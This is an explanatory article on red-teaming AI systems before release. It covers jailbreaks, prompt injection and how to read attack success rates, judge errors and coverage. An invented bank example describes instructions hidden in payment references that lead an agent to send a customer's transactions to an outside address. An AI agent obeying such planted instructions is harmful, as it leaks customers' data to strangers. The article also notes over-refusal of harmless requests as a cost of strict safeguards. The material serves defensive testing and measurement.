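# Adversarial Testing of AI Systems Before Release: Attack Success Rates, Coverage and Release Targets

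## What adversarial testing before release is and how it is run

Adversarial testing of an AI system, usually called red teaming, means attacking the system with its owner's permission before the public or a company's customers use it. Testers act as someone trying to misuse the system or turn it against its users, so that they can find its failures before a real attacker does. Most of this work now concerns systems built around a large language model, a program that is trained on huge amounts of text and answers requests in ordinary language. The developer's own staff, outside specialists and automated tools all carry out attacks.

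The term "red team" dates from the Cold War. In the early 1960s the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, ran simulations for the US military in which a red team represented the Soviet Union and a blue team the United States. By the 1970s, the US government and its contractors were sending "tiger teams" to break into time-sharing computers, which many people used at once over communication lines. The teams almost always got in. Their work grew into the penetration test, an authorised attack on a computer system that produces a list of weaknesses to repair. Chatbots introduced a different kind of failure. In 2016 users provoked Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, into posting racist messages to a large audience. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) cites this case in arguing that companies should attack such systems before putting them into production.

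### How it differs from a penetration test

The same attack on a language model can work on one try and fail on the next, whereas a break-in to a payroll database is obvious when it succeeds and can normally be repeated until somebody fixes the flaw. A model's outputs vary because it usually picks its words partly at random and because the outside sources it draws on change from day to day. The Japan AI Safety Institute, a government body, warns in its *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) that an attack that fails during the test may succeed once the system is in use, and that one that succeeded once may not succeed again. A tester who makes a single try at an attack that works one time in twenty has a 95 percent chance of missing it. The Institute therefore advises teams to set clear criteria for success and a matching number of tries.

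Teams can differ on what counts as a successful attack. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for a phishing e-mail, a fraudulent message that tricks the reader into giving up a password, and the chatbot writes one but leaves the company's name blank and adds a warning. One team would count this as a success for the attacker and another would not, so their results would differ even if the chatbot behaved identically for both. Some findings do no direct harm, such as a reply that reveals how the system works internally. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants these fixed too, because an attacker can use them to prepare further attacks.

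People can phrase a request in endless ways, so testers cannot try them all and have to choose which to try based on risk. Testers may also have less time and money than the attackers they imitate. A real attack may therefore succeed even if every attack in the exercise fails.

### The basic terms

Testers attack the target system, which is the model together with its instructions, filters, tools and settings. Many companies rent their model from another firm, and a well-tested model does not make the system around it secure. A safeguard is anything that stops harmful use, such as a filter that holds back any reply containing a credit card number. Developers train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, limit the data it can reach and monitor users' accounts.

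A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI system to do something its safeguards should prevent. For example, a company may instruct its chatbot never to write phishing emails. A user who gets one by telling the chatbot to ignore that instruction has jailbroken it. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. It is more serious because an attacker can reuse it without devising a new method for each request.

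In a prompt injection, someone attacks the user by hiding instructions in material that an AI agent (a model that can use tools) reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page, and hidden text on the page might cause the agent to recommend a fraudulent site. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls this *indirect* prompt injection and uses *direct* prompt injection for much of what other people call jailbreaking. Limiting "prompt injection" to hidden instructions is more useful for testing, because a user and a stranger who plants text on a web page have quite different access to the system.

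The judge decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a person, a fixed rule or another model. The simplest automatic judge is a list of forbidden words. Purpura and colleagues note that such a list is easy to control but does not account for meaning, so a list containing "password" will miss a fraudulent message that asks for "your secret code". Trained text classifiers handle rewording better, and many teams now use a second language model to judge the replies.

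Stricter safeguards usually cause over-refusal, where a system refuses harmless requests. For example, a chatbot might decline to explain card fraud to a customer who wants to avoid it. A system that refused everything would resist every jailbreak but be useless, so a sensible programme also tests its target with harmless requests.

In adversarial testing, a red team checks whether an attacker can get at a model's abilities through the system as released. A capability evaluation measures what the model can do without restrictions, for example whether it can find a flaw in a piece of software. Testers in a capability evaluation want a cooperative model and may switch off safeguards to get one. A developer needs both kinds of test to know how much a jailbreak matters, because a model that can write convincing fraud in forty languages may reliably decline to do so, and a weak model may comply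 with every request but produce nothing a criminal could use.

### An invented example: the bank agent

A hypothetical bank plans to release a customer-service agent that runs on a language model rented from an outside developer. The agent can read accounts and send messages to customers and to e-mail addresses outside the bank. Because many customers share joint or business accounts, the agent has technical access to every account, but its instructions are to open only those that the logged-in customer holds. An output filter checks its replies in the chat window for account numbers that belong to someone else.

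The bank first needs a threat model, a document that states who might attack, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. The bank settles on two attackers, both of whom want money or data they can sell. One is a logged-in customer, or a thief with a stolen login, who has patience, no inside knowledge and whatever jailbreaks are circulating online. The other is a stranger who cannot talk to the agent but can pay a few cents into a customer's account and write anything in the payment reference, which the agent will later read. The bank leaves dishonest employees and tampering with the model's training to other tests.

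From the threat model the bank draws up attack goals, each of them one forbidden outcome that the testers try to obtain:

1. The agent tells a logged-in user something from another customer's account.
2. The agent sends a customer's account data to an address outside the bank, on instructions that a stranger hid in a payment reference.
3. The agent, at a user's prompting, sends another customer a message in the bank's name that asks for a password or card code.

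The bank sets an attempt budget of ten, which means the attacker gets ten tries at each goal before it counts as a failure for him.

The next step is to write down the success criteria. An attack achieves the second goal if the message tool's log shows that a message containing a balance, an account number or at least one transaction was sent to an outside address. A draft that a filter stops does not count. This goal can be checked with a fixed rule applied to the log, and the first with another rule that compares replies with the test accounts. The bank appoints a person to judge the third goal, because a fraudulent message can be worded in too many ways for a fixed rule to cover.

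### The steps of a programme

Several organisations have published procedures for such a test. One is OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit foundation that issues security guidance for software. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* has a short list that starts with objectives and scope and includes threat modelling, attack scenarios and risk assessment. The Japanese guide has fifteen steps and begins with the decision to set up a team and its budget. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), dated October 20, is newer and focuses more on attack. It organises the work by phase, roughly in the order an intruder would proceed, whereas OWASP's earlier *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) organised it by where to look: the model, the implementation, the infrastructure and the behaviour of the running system.

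The middle column below follows how NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described the draft while it was open for public comment in July. The right-hand column applies each phase to the invented bank.

| Phase | Work | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set objectives, assemble the team, agree rules of engagement | Threat model, three goals, ten tries each, attacks on a test copy only |
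| Reconnaissance | Learn how the target behaves and what defends it, for instance by inferring the model family from the way it refuses | Note which requests the agent declines, and in what words |
| Attack surface mapping | Chart every point where someone can reach or influence the system | Chat window, payment references, message tool |
| Exploitation | Carry out the attacks | Jailbreaks in the chat, hidden text in payment references |
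| Persistence | See whether a compromise outlasts one session or opens up restricted actions | Check whether an old payment reference still steers the agent a week later |
| Impact assessment | Establish what data got out, how far the damage could spread and how severe it is | Estimate how many customers a stranger could reach with cheap payments |
| Reporting | Score the results so that others can reproduce them, and explain them to executives, engineers and compliance staff | Success rates by goal, with the logs |
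| Remediation | Repair, add a means of detecting each confirmed attack, and keep the attack as a test for future versions | Restrict the message tool, replay the successful attacks |

The Japan AI Safety Institute wants the person who plans the attacks to be independent of the manager responsible for the product, and recommends including people who know the field in which the product will be used. For the bank, that would mean a fraud investigator as well as a security engineer. The bank must also decide how much to tell the attackers about the system. They know nothing about its internals in black-box testing, a good deal in white-box testing, and something in between in grey-box testing. Black-box testing is closer to the position of a stranger attacking the system. White-box testing should find more per day of work, because the attackers don't have to guess which filters exist.

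garak is an open-source scanner that automates adversarial testing. It was first released in 2023 and is now maintained by the chip maker Nvidia. A component called a generator connects the scanner to the target. Probes send prompts designed to make the target fail, and optional "buffs" first encode, paraphrase or translate those prompts. Detectors check each response for the failure the probe was designed to cause, and evaluators turn the results into scores. Besides bare models, garak can test agents and applications through their web interfaces, so the bank could use it to test the whole agent.

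Such a scan is cheap. Aracan (2026), in *Red team your AI model with garak*, writes for a team that wants to test an internal chatbot on hardware it already owns, though in her scenario the team has already shipped the chatbot. The Japan AI Safety Institute cautions that automated scans report many false successes, so experts need to check the results by hand, and that prepared attacks do not fit the peculiarities of a given system. No general-purpose scanner comes with a list of which customer holds which account, so the bank would have to write any check that depends on that list itself.

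Prepared attacks of this kind are static, while adaptive attacks change in response to what the target does. Human experts adapt by reading each reply before choosing the next move, and software can do the same. In the common design that Purpura and colleagues describe, one language model writes an attack, a second evaluates the target's reply, and the first repeatedly revises its attack based on these evaluations. The Japanese guide recommends first using automated tools to learn which general methods work, then having people, assisted by AI agents, carry out attacks tailored to the system.

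Before the first attack, the team agrees when to stop and whom to call if something breaks. It then logs everything, because a successful attack is hard to reproduce without a record when the system's output varies from run to run. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends keeping every log the tools can produce, recording all typed inputs, and taking screenshots of each successful attack.

### One scored attempt

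The bank's testers work on a copy of the system filled with invented customers. For the second goal, one tester plays the stranger and makes a small payment with hidden instructions in the reference. Another plays the customer, logs in and asks what payments arrived this week. On the first three tries, the agent lists the payments and does nothing else. On the fourth, with the same reference and question, it also sends the customer's last ten transactions to the outside address.

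The message tool's log meets the written criterion, so the judge records a success on try four of ten. The reply in the chat window looks normal. A judge that read only the conversation, or a tester who stopped after three tries, would have recorded a failure. The output filter does not stop the attack because it checks only replies to the customer, not outgoing messages.

Testers judge an attack's severity separately from whether it succeeded. They usually consider how likely the attack is and how much damage it would do. Both factors support the testers' high rating here, since the attacker needs only a few cents and an account number, the victim has made no mistake, and the data are taken before anybody notices. A reply that revealed the agent's instructions but no customer's data would rank lower.

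The bank prefers to fix the problem by changing the message tool so that it accepts only addresses the customer has registered. It could instead add an instruction telling the agent to ignore commands in payment references, but that might lower the attack success rate without removing the vulnerability, because the attack works by getting the agent to depart from its instructions. The retest replays the successful attempt from the log, adds some variants and repeats a set of ordinary requests. The tool now blocks one of the ordinary requests, in which a customer asks the agent to send a statement to her accountant. This is over-refusal, and somebody at the bank has to decide whether the protection justifies blocking such requests.

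The results then go to whoever decides on release. Under the Japanese guide, the attackers write a first report with the actual inputs and responses, the reasons for counting each success, and whether the operators noticed the attack. The managers who develop the product then write the final report, adding the business impact, and present it to senior management "if necessary". Management must approve the plan for repairs. But the people who decide how the final report presents the findings also have a release schedule to keep, so a bank might prefer to send senior management the attackers' own report as well.

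OWASP's eight phases end with remediation and do not include the decision to release. An organisation that wants to tie that decision to the test results sets a release gate, a condition the system must meet before release. The bank's gate might be that no high-severity finding remains open. Model developers often publish their tests and results in a system card, a report that accompanies the model.

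Two numbers often sum up the results. The attack success rate is the share of attack goals or attempts that the judge counted as successful under stated conditions. Coverage is the share of a defined space of risks, attack types, languages or product surfaces that the tests reached.

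## What an attack success rate measures

In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents in a public competition run by the security firm Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The agents ran on 22 different models in 44 simulated settings. The organisers' paper, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), reports that about 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 successes, a rate of 3.4 percent. It also reports a success rate of 12.7 percent per user session and 100 percent per forbidden behaviour, because every model produced each behaviour at least once. All three rates describe the same month of attacks, so someone who saw only one could conclude that the agents were fairly safe or hopelessly insecure, depending on which it was.

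### The probability behind the rate

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like a poll result. A pollster questions a thousand people to learn about a whole country, and a red team tries some attacks to learn about all attacks of that kind. A threat model defines that larger set of attacks and has three parts. The success criteria define which responses count as system failures. The goal distribution lists the forbidden outcomes that attackers want and how often they want each. The conditions cover whatever else affects the attack, such as the attacker's knowledge, tools and number of tries. Together, the three parts determine a single true probability that an attack on a randomly drawn goal succeeds.

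Testers never see that probability and can only estimate it. They use a judge, which makes mistakes, in place of the success criteria, and a written list of goals in place of the goal distribution. For the invented bank, they might want to know the chance that a stranger with ten payment references gets a customer's data out. Their estimate will be off if the references they use in the test are unlike a real thief's.

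Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft set two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own probability. In their example of incoherence, a drug trial compares the share of patients alive after two years on a new treatment with the share alive after three years on the old one. A higher share for the new treatment would not show that it is better, however many patients were enrolled. A precise criterion is not enough either, since a test could count every response containing the word "hibiscus" as a failure without measuring anything about safety.

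These requirements apply when someone uses the rate to claim that one system is safer than another or that a fix worked. A red team that only wants to find weaknesses can ignore them, since a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

### How the number of tries changes the quantity

In 2023 Huang and colleagues reported that their jailbreak, which changes the settings a model uses to choose words, succeeded on 89% of a list of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. An existing method called GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, succeeded on only 31%. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined the comparison and found that, for each request, the new method tried 49 settings and drew eight responses from each, 392 in all. A scoring model then picked the most promising response for the judge. GCG refined its string over 500 steps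 but drew only one response, at the end.

The arithmetic of repeated tries explains how much this can matter. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If a model complies with a request one time in a hundred, an attacker who tries 392 times has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who tries once will almost always fail. The two published figures therefore do not show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 of the strings it produced along the way worked.

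They then ran the experiment again with 49 responses per request under every setting, and most of the new method's apparent strength turned out to come from repeated attempts. The success rate of a single response from the 13B model stayed near 0.2 under almost all settings, except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the choice of words is). The share of requests with at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from practically zero to slightly above it, and a 3 percent chance per response gives a 78 percent chance of at least one success in 49.

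Simply repeating a request can rival sophisticated jailbreaks. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request, with a baseline that got one try with the unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, their best jailbreak scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests to that model unaltered, 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The comparison is rough, because the judges differed and the repeats used a temperature of 2.0, twice the highest value in Huang and colleagues' experiments. It is still a good reason to distrust claims that a new jailbreak is effective if it has not been compared with repetition using the same number of attempts.

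Testers can also combine the results of several attack methods in different ways. Suppose each of ten methods achieves a different ten of a hundred goals. The attack success rate is 100 percent if a goal counts as achieved when any method works, but 10 percent if testers report the best single method. Published studies have used "Top-1" for both calculations. The first figure is more relevant to an attacker who will try every method, and the second comes closer to measuring a universal jailbreak.

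### A worked case: Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 with results from Agent Red Teaming (ART), a benchmark that Gray Swan built from attacks submitted to the competition. Willison (2025) transcribed the launch chart in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred. The corresponding rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro on the same chart were 12.5, 60.7 and 92.0 percent.

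If every attack attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of succeeding, the formula would give a success rate of about 38 percent after ten tries and 99 percent after a hundred. The reported figures are lower because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks on the easy scenarios succeed early, so further tries on them add nothing to the rate, while attacks on the hard ones may fail all hundred times. Whenever the chances differ between scenarios, the overall rate rises more slowly than the formula predicts from the average chance.

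The last two columns below are invented, to show that the figures can be reproduced with little variation between scenarios. In both columns, 63 percent of scenarios have a 7.5 percent chance of failing on each try. In one column the remaining scenarios never fail, and in the other they fail once in 10,000 tries.

| Tries | Reported for Opus 4.5 (%) | All scenarios at 4.7% | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at zero | 63% of scenarios at 7.5%, the rest at 0.01% |
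|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 33.6 | 38 | 34 | 34 |
| 100 | 63.0 | 99 | 63 | 63 |
| 10,000 | – | 100 | 63 | 86 |

Both invented versions fit all three reported numbers, and a test with a hundred tries cannot distinguish them, but they differ by 23 points for an attacker who can try 10,000 times.

Real data show this kind of variety. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful requests. Each individual request followed the formula, but the average rose more slowly for most models because a few requests had extremely small chances of success. Individual attacks vary too. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, repeated 384 attacks 50 times each against one simulated application and found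 many with success rates near zero and others well above it. Researchers disagree about the shape of such curves when the number of tries is large. Schaeffer and colleagues explain them by a power law with a fixed exponent, whereas Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, finds that the exponent drifts as the number of tries grows.

The 4.7 percent also depends on which attacks Gray Swan used. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes them as "very strong", and according to Anthropic's system card, Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked on several models. An ordinary malicious web page would presumably succeed less often. But people had developed these attacks on other models, and someone who worked on Opus 4.5 specifically might succeed more often, as Anthropic expects of determined attackers.

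For coding, Anthropic used a different Gray Swan tool, Shade, which adapts its attacks to the target. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering, Shade succeeded 0.3 percent of the time with one attempt and 10.0 percent with 200. Without extended thinking, the figures were 0.7 and 17.5 percent. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* instead gives 4.7, 33.6 and 63.0 percent as the results for coding environments. A security manager relying on the article would greatly overestimate how easily coding agents were hijacked in Anthropic's test.

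Anthropic's other tests of the same model show how much the attack success rate depends on the rest of the set-up. When Opus 4.5 operated a computer without extended thinking, attackers given 200 attempts succeeded in 28.6 percent of cases, or 14.3 percent with Anthropic's additional safeguards switched on. With extended thinking, no attack succeeded. For browsing, Anthropic divided the successes by the number of attacks the model came across, because models take different routes through a website and some never reach the planted text. This is sensible, but the resulting rate can't be compared with one calculated over all planted attacks. Newer models also do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of 2.0 percent for Claude Opus 5 on a later Gray Swan test with 15 attempts.

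### What a judge's mistakes do to the rate

Suppose an attack really achieves a share a of its goals. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge counts as successes. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The judge then correctly counts TPR × a of all goals and adds FPR × (1 − a) by mistake, so that

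expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

When 1 percent of attacks on a system succeed, a judge with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.9 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.05 will produce a measured rate of 5.85 percent, with 0.9 percent from real successes and 4.95 percent from failed attacks counted as successes. About 85 percent of the counted successes are false, and even a system that resisted every attack would have a measured rate of 5 percent. A judge with a TPR of 0.6 and an FPR of zero misses real successes, so a true rate of 8 percent would produce a measured rate of 4.8 percent. If a company set a limit of 5 percent and used the first judge on the system with the 1 percent rate and the second judge on the system with the 8 percent rate, it would reject the first system and accept the second.

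Using the same judge for both systems does not always solve the problem, because a judge may handle one system's style of answering better than another's. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent and a judge that correctly classifies 80 percent of the responses from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, it gives one a rate of 60 percent and the other 46 percent. They also point to published results in which the order of two models depended on the judge. A rule-based judge counted an attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues as successful on 24 percent of requests to Claude Haiku and 40 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64 and 36 percent.

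The equation covers a single attempt. Allowing more attempts per goal also gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a false positive rate of 0.05 applied independently to each of ten attempts, a system that never failed would appear to fail on about 40 percent of goals.

#### How reliable current judges are

Recent measurements of judges disagree widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges with human labels on one set of 400 responses and another of 330 that contained no refusals. The best judge was JADES, which breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each. Its false positive rate was 5.8 percent on the first set and 3.9 percent on the second. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark agreed with the human labels on 85.5 percent of the second set, but only 64.7 percent of the successes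 it counted were real, because 257 of the 330 responses were failures that it could wrongly count as successes.

An FPR of 4 to 6 percent is a serious problem when measuring a true rate of 1 or 2 percent. The problem may be smaller in practice when a well-defended system mostly gives plain refusals, which should be easier to judge than the answers in the second set. Mu also cautions that the first set comes from the team that invented JADES, so JADES's lead on the second set is more convincing.

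*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is much more pessimistic. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels for responses that four open models had given under five kinds of attack. An automatic judge had flagged all of these responses as harmful, but people agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22 percent. On a balanced selection of the responses, four other judges did little better than chance on average. Because the researchers labelled only responses that the first judge had flagged, they tested the other judges on difficult cases, and the results do not show that half of all automatic verdicts are wrong. They also could not measure how many real successes the first judge had missed.

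This finding applies most directly to attacks that involve many attempts. In one such attack, best-of-N, the attacker sends up to 10,000 randomly altered copies of a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. An attacker who searches thousands of responses for one the judge will flag is bound to find the judge's mistakes as well as the model's.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that classifiers trained to judge jailbreaks count too many successes, while general language models used as judges miss many. A sentence of refusal can apparently mislead some language models, even when harmful content follows it.

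Judges seem to do better in tests of agents. *ASPI* (2026) tested prompt injection against agents that ask their users to clarify a task. Language models and people agreed on whether an attack had succeeded with a kappa of about 0.9, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Whether an agent carried out a planted instruction is probably easier to settle than whether a piece of advice is harmful. The bank's message log makes an attack's success easier to settle in the same way.

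#### Correcting for the errors

Testers who know their judge's error rates can solve the equation for the true rate, as in the Rogan–Gladen estimator that *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first judge above, this correction turns 5.85 percent back into 1 percent. But testers have to estimate the FPR from a sample of human labels, and at low rates a small error in that estimate changes the corrected rate a lot. If they put the FPR at 4 percent instead of 5, the corrected rate is 2.2 percent, and if they put it at 6, the result is below zero. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead converts a limit on the true rate into the rate the judge would report at that limit. For the same judge, a limit of 5 percent becomes 9.25 percent.

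*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends a simpler correction for classifiers that count too many successes, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its counted successes that are real. Precision depends on how common real successes are, so testers cannot take it from somebody else's data. The judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 has a precision of 95 percent when half of all attacks succeed and 15 percent when one in a hundred does.

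*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within the limits of an authorised task, reports several figures. One is a lower bound that counts only violations that a mechanical check can confirm. A second adds the violations that only a judge found, without correcting for the judge's errors. A third corrects this total for the judge's measured errors to check how much they matter. Unlike a single percentage, these figures show how much of the result depends on the judge.

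### Which goals are on the list

Chu and colleagues wrote their 160 "harmful" requests to match 16 kinds of use that large AI companies prohibit. Without any jailbreak, the success rate on the first try was between 0.31 and 0.52, depending on the model, and as high as 0.94 in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that the rates were high because many requests were harmless, such as one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering one of these counted the same as helping with a crime. The 0.83 success rate that plain repetition achieved on the same list is therefore somewhat less alarming than it seems.

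Chouldechova and colleagues checked all ten requests in the political activities category against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Answering one request would clearly have broken the policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests began with "Can you", which a model could reasonably take as a question about its abilities. Chu and colleagues had concluded that jailbreaks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 succeeded most often in this category, at a rate over 0.80, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues consider that conclusion misleading, which seems right given that only one of the ten requests was a clear violation.

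A list of goals can also make a system look safer than it is. If attackers achieve two goals out of twenty, the success rate is 10 percent. Adding twenty goals that no attacker could achieve lowers the rate to 5 percent without any change to the system. Similarly, a higher rate for one kind of risk does not necessarily mean that the system is weaker against it, because the goals in that category may be easier to achieve.

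The mix of attacks has a similar effect. In the Gray Swan competition, instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions, and attacks typed directly into the chat succeeded in 5.7 percent. The overall rate of 12.7 percent depends on how often participants chose each type. With equal numbers of both, it would have been about 16 percent, even with the same agents and equally skilled attackers.

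### What an average hides

An attack success rate normally gives every success the same weight. Suppose the bank expands its test to a hundred goals and attackers achieve five of them. The rate is 5 percent whether those five goals were to reveal part of the agent's instructions or to send account data to a stranger.

Judges often discard information about severity before anyone calculates an average. *A Coin Flip for Safety* had labellers rate responses from 1 to 5, then counted every rating of 3 or higher as harmful. Level 3 includes answers with significant caveats or incomplete instructions, while level 5 is full compliance. The labellers also rated the model's willingness to comply, so malicious code that would not run could count as harmful. Mu merged partial and full successes for the main comparison. Both choices are defensible for studying judges, but a bank or a model developer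 deciding on release needs to know what an attacker could have done with the answer.

A low average can also hide goals on which attacks always succeed. If test attackers fail on 95 goals and succeed on every try at the other five, a real attacker who learns of those five has no reason to try the rest. Reporting the success rate for each goal, along with its severity rating, would reveal this.

### What a report must state

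Published documents differ in how much of this they include. In 2026 VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* compared the safety documents of four developers, and only Anthropic's showed how success against prompt injection rose with the number of attempts. OpenAI's gave a single score. Chouldechova and colleagues ask developers and researchers to define what they are measuring, make sure that the quantities are comparable, check that the requests really are harmful, and report the judge's performance separately for each target system and attack method. Putting these recommendations together with the problems above, a report should state:

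- the exact target system, including the model version, its settings and which safeguards were on;
- the attacker's access and knowledge, and whether the attacks were static or adaptive;
- where the attack goals came from, and which rule or policy each success would break;
- the attempt budget, and preferably the rates at several budgets;
- what one unit in the denominator is (a goal, a session, an attempt or an attack that the model encountered) and how many units there were, since a rate from a few dozen carries wide uncertainty;
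- how the testers combined different attack methods;
- the judge, with its true and false positive rates on a human-labelled sample from the same test;
- results by goal or type of attack, with the severity of each success.

The bank could report this in a few sentences. An attacker with no inside knowledge had ten tries in each of 40 scenarios against the version intended for release, with its output filter on. In two scenarios, or 5 percent, the agent sent account data to an outside address. A fixed rule identified both cases in the message log, and a person who read a sample of the other logs found no successes the rule had missed. In one of the two cases, the attack worked on the first try and exposed a customer's full list of transactions.

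## What coverage measures

The bank's testers measured a success rate of 5 percent in 40 scenarios, but that rate may not hold in scenarios they left out. Coverage is the share of a set that the tests include, so it can't be calculated until someone defines the full set. For example, if the 40 scenarios include all three of the bank's attack goals, they cover 100 percent of the goals, but if they are all in English and the bank serves customers in four languages, they cover only 25 percent of the languages.

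Full coverage is easy to reach when the categories are few and broad. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an attack tool a "coverage score" that counts how many of six threat categories it activated, so six well-chosen prompts could be enough for the maximum score.

### Choosing the whole

Testers can divide the space by what goes wrong (risk categories), by how the attacker proceeds (attack types), by language and medium, or by the part of the product under attack. Each division can expose gaps that the others miss. Purpura and colleagues cite GPT-4, which was vulnerable to attacks in languages with little training text because its safety training had not included them. A test in English could have covered every risk category and still missed this weakness. *ASTRAL* (2025) defines coverage over risk category,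 writing style and persuasion technique together, and suggests adding language.

Many teams start from a published catalogue of risks and attack types. OWASP (2026) released its latest Top 10 for LLM Applications on August 3. According to SC World's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency (a system can do more than it should). The other seven are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which systems store text for searching), and improper output handling.

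The list covers security risks to an application, so it has no separate category for a user who gets help with a crime. Its categories are also broad. The bank's first two goals both fall under sensitive information disclosure, and a single test of either would count as covering that category. Attacks on the running agent cannot cover poisoned training data. OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for agents, which the bank would also need.

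MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue from the American nonprofit MITRE, lists the tactics and techniques of people who attack AI systems. It is more useful for choosing attacks than for deciding which outcomes matter to a bank. The list also keeps growing. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques in September 2025, and the security vendor Vectra AI, in *MITRE ATLAS explained*, counted 84 in November. A team that had tried every technique listed in September would have covered at most 79 percent of the list in November. ATLAS grades techniques by the evidence behind them, such as whether researchers have shown that they work, so an attack that nobody has thought of cannot be on the list.

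A developer's usage policy is a third possible source. It lists what users may not do with a model, and those prohibited uses are natural goals for jailbreak tests. Policies differ between developers, however. Purpura and colleagues describe OpenAI's as stressing legal compliance and privacy, while Meta's addresses election interference. Because a usage policy covers users, it leaves out attacks by other people, such as a stranger who hides instructions in a payment reference. It also leaves out risks specific to the bank's joint accounts, which the developer doesn't know about. The bank has to add its own risks to whichever catalogue it uses.

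### Combinations and pairwise testing

Suppose the bank settles on eight risks, six attack types, four languages and three surfaces (the chat window, payment references and the message tool). These make 8 × 6 × 4 × 3 = 576 cells. At ten tries per cell, a full test takes 5,760 attempts, which is manageable for software but too many for a small team of people. Larger grids are impractical even for software. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *STELLAR*, a study from BMW and the Technical University of Munich, that eight features with five values each give more than 390,000 combinations. At five seconds per test, these would take over 20 days.

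Pairwise testing, the simplest form of combinatorial testing, reduces the number of tests needed. Testers choose tests so that every pair of values from two different dimensions appears in at least one test. The bank needs at least 48 tests, because there are 8 × 6 = 48 pairs of a risk and an attack type, and each test covers only one such pair.

Forty-eight tests are also enough. Number the risks 0 to 7 and the attack types 0 to 5, and add the two numbers for each test. The remainder after dividing the sum by 4 selects the language, and the remainder after dividing it by 3 selects the surface. Every pair of values then occurs somewhere. (Some cells may be impossible in practice, such as a long conversation inside a payment reference. The bank should remove these from the grid before it designs the tests.)

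How much these 48 tests cover depends on what the bank counts:

| What the bank counts | Number in the grid | Reached by the 48 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Risks, attack types, languages and surfaces, taken singly | 21 | 100% |
| Pairs of values | 158 | 100% |
| Combinations of three values | 504 | 38% |
| Full cells | 576 | 8% |

The tests can therefore miss a weakness that depends on three values. Suppose the agent reveals account data only when an attacker imitates an official notice in Polish. That is one of 192 combinations of a risk, an attack type and a language, and the 48 tests cover a quarter of them. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that a pairwise design leaves the remaining values unconstrained, and that designs that guarantee larger combinations require more tests. The bank would need at least 192 tests to cover every combination of three values.

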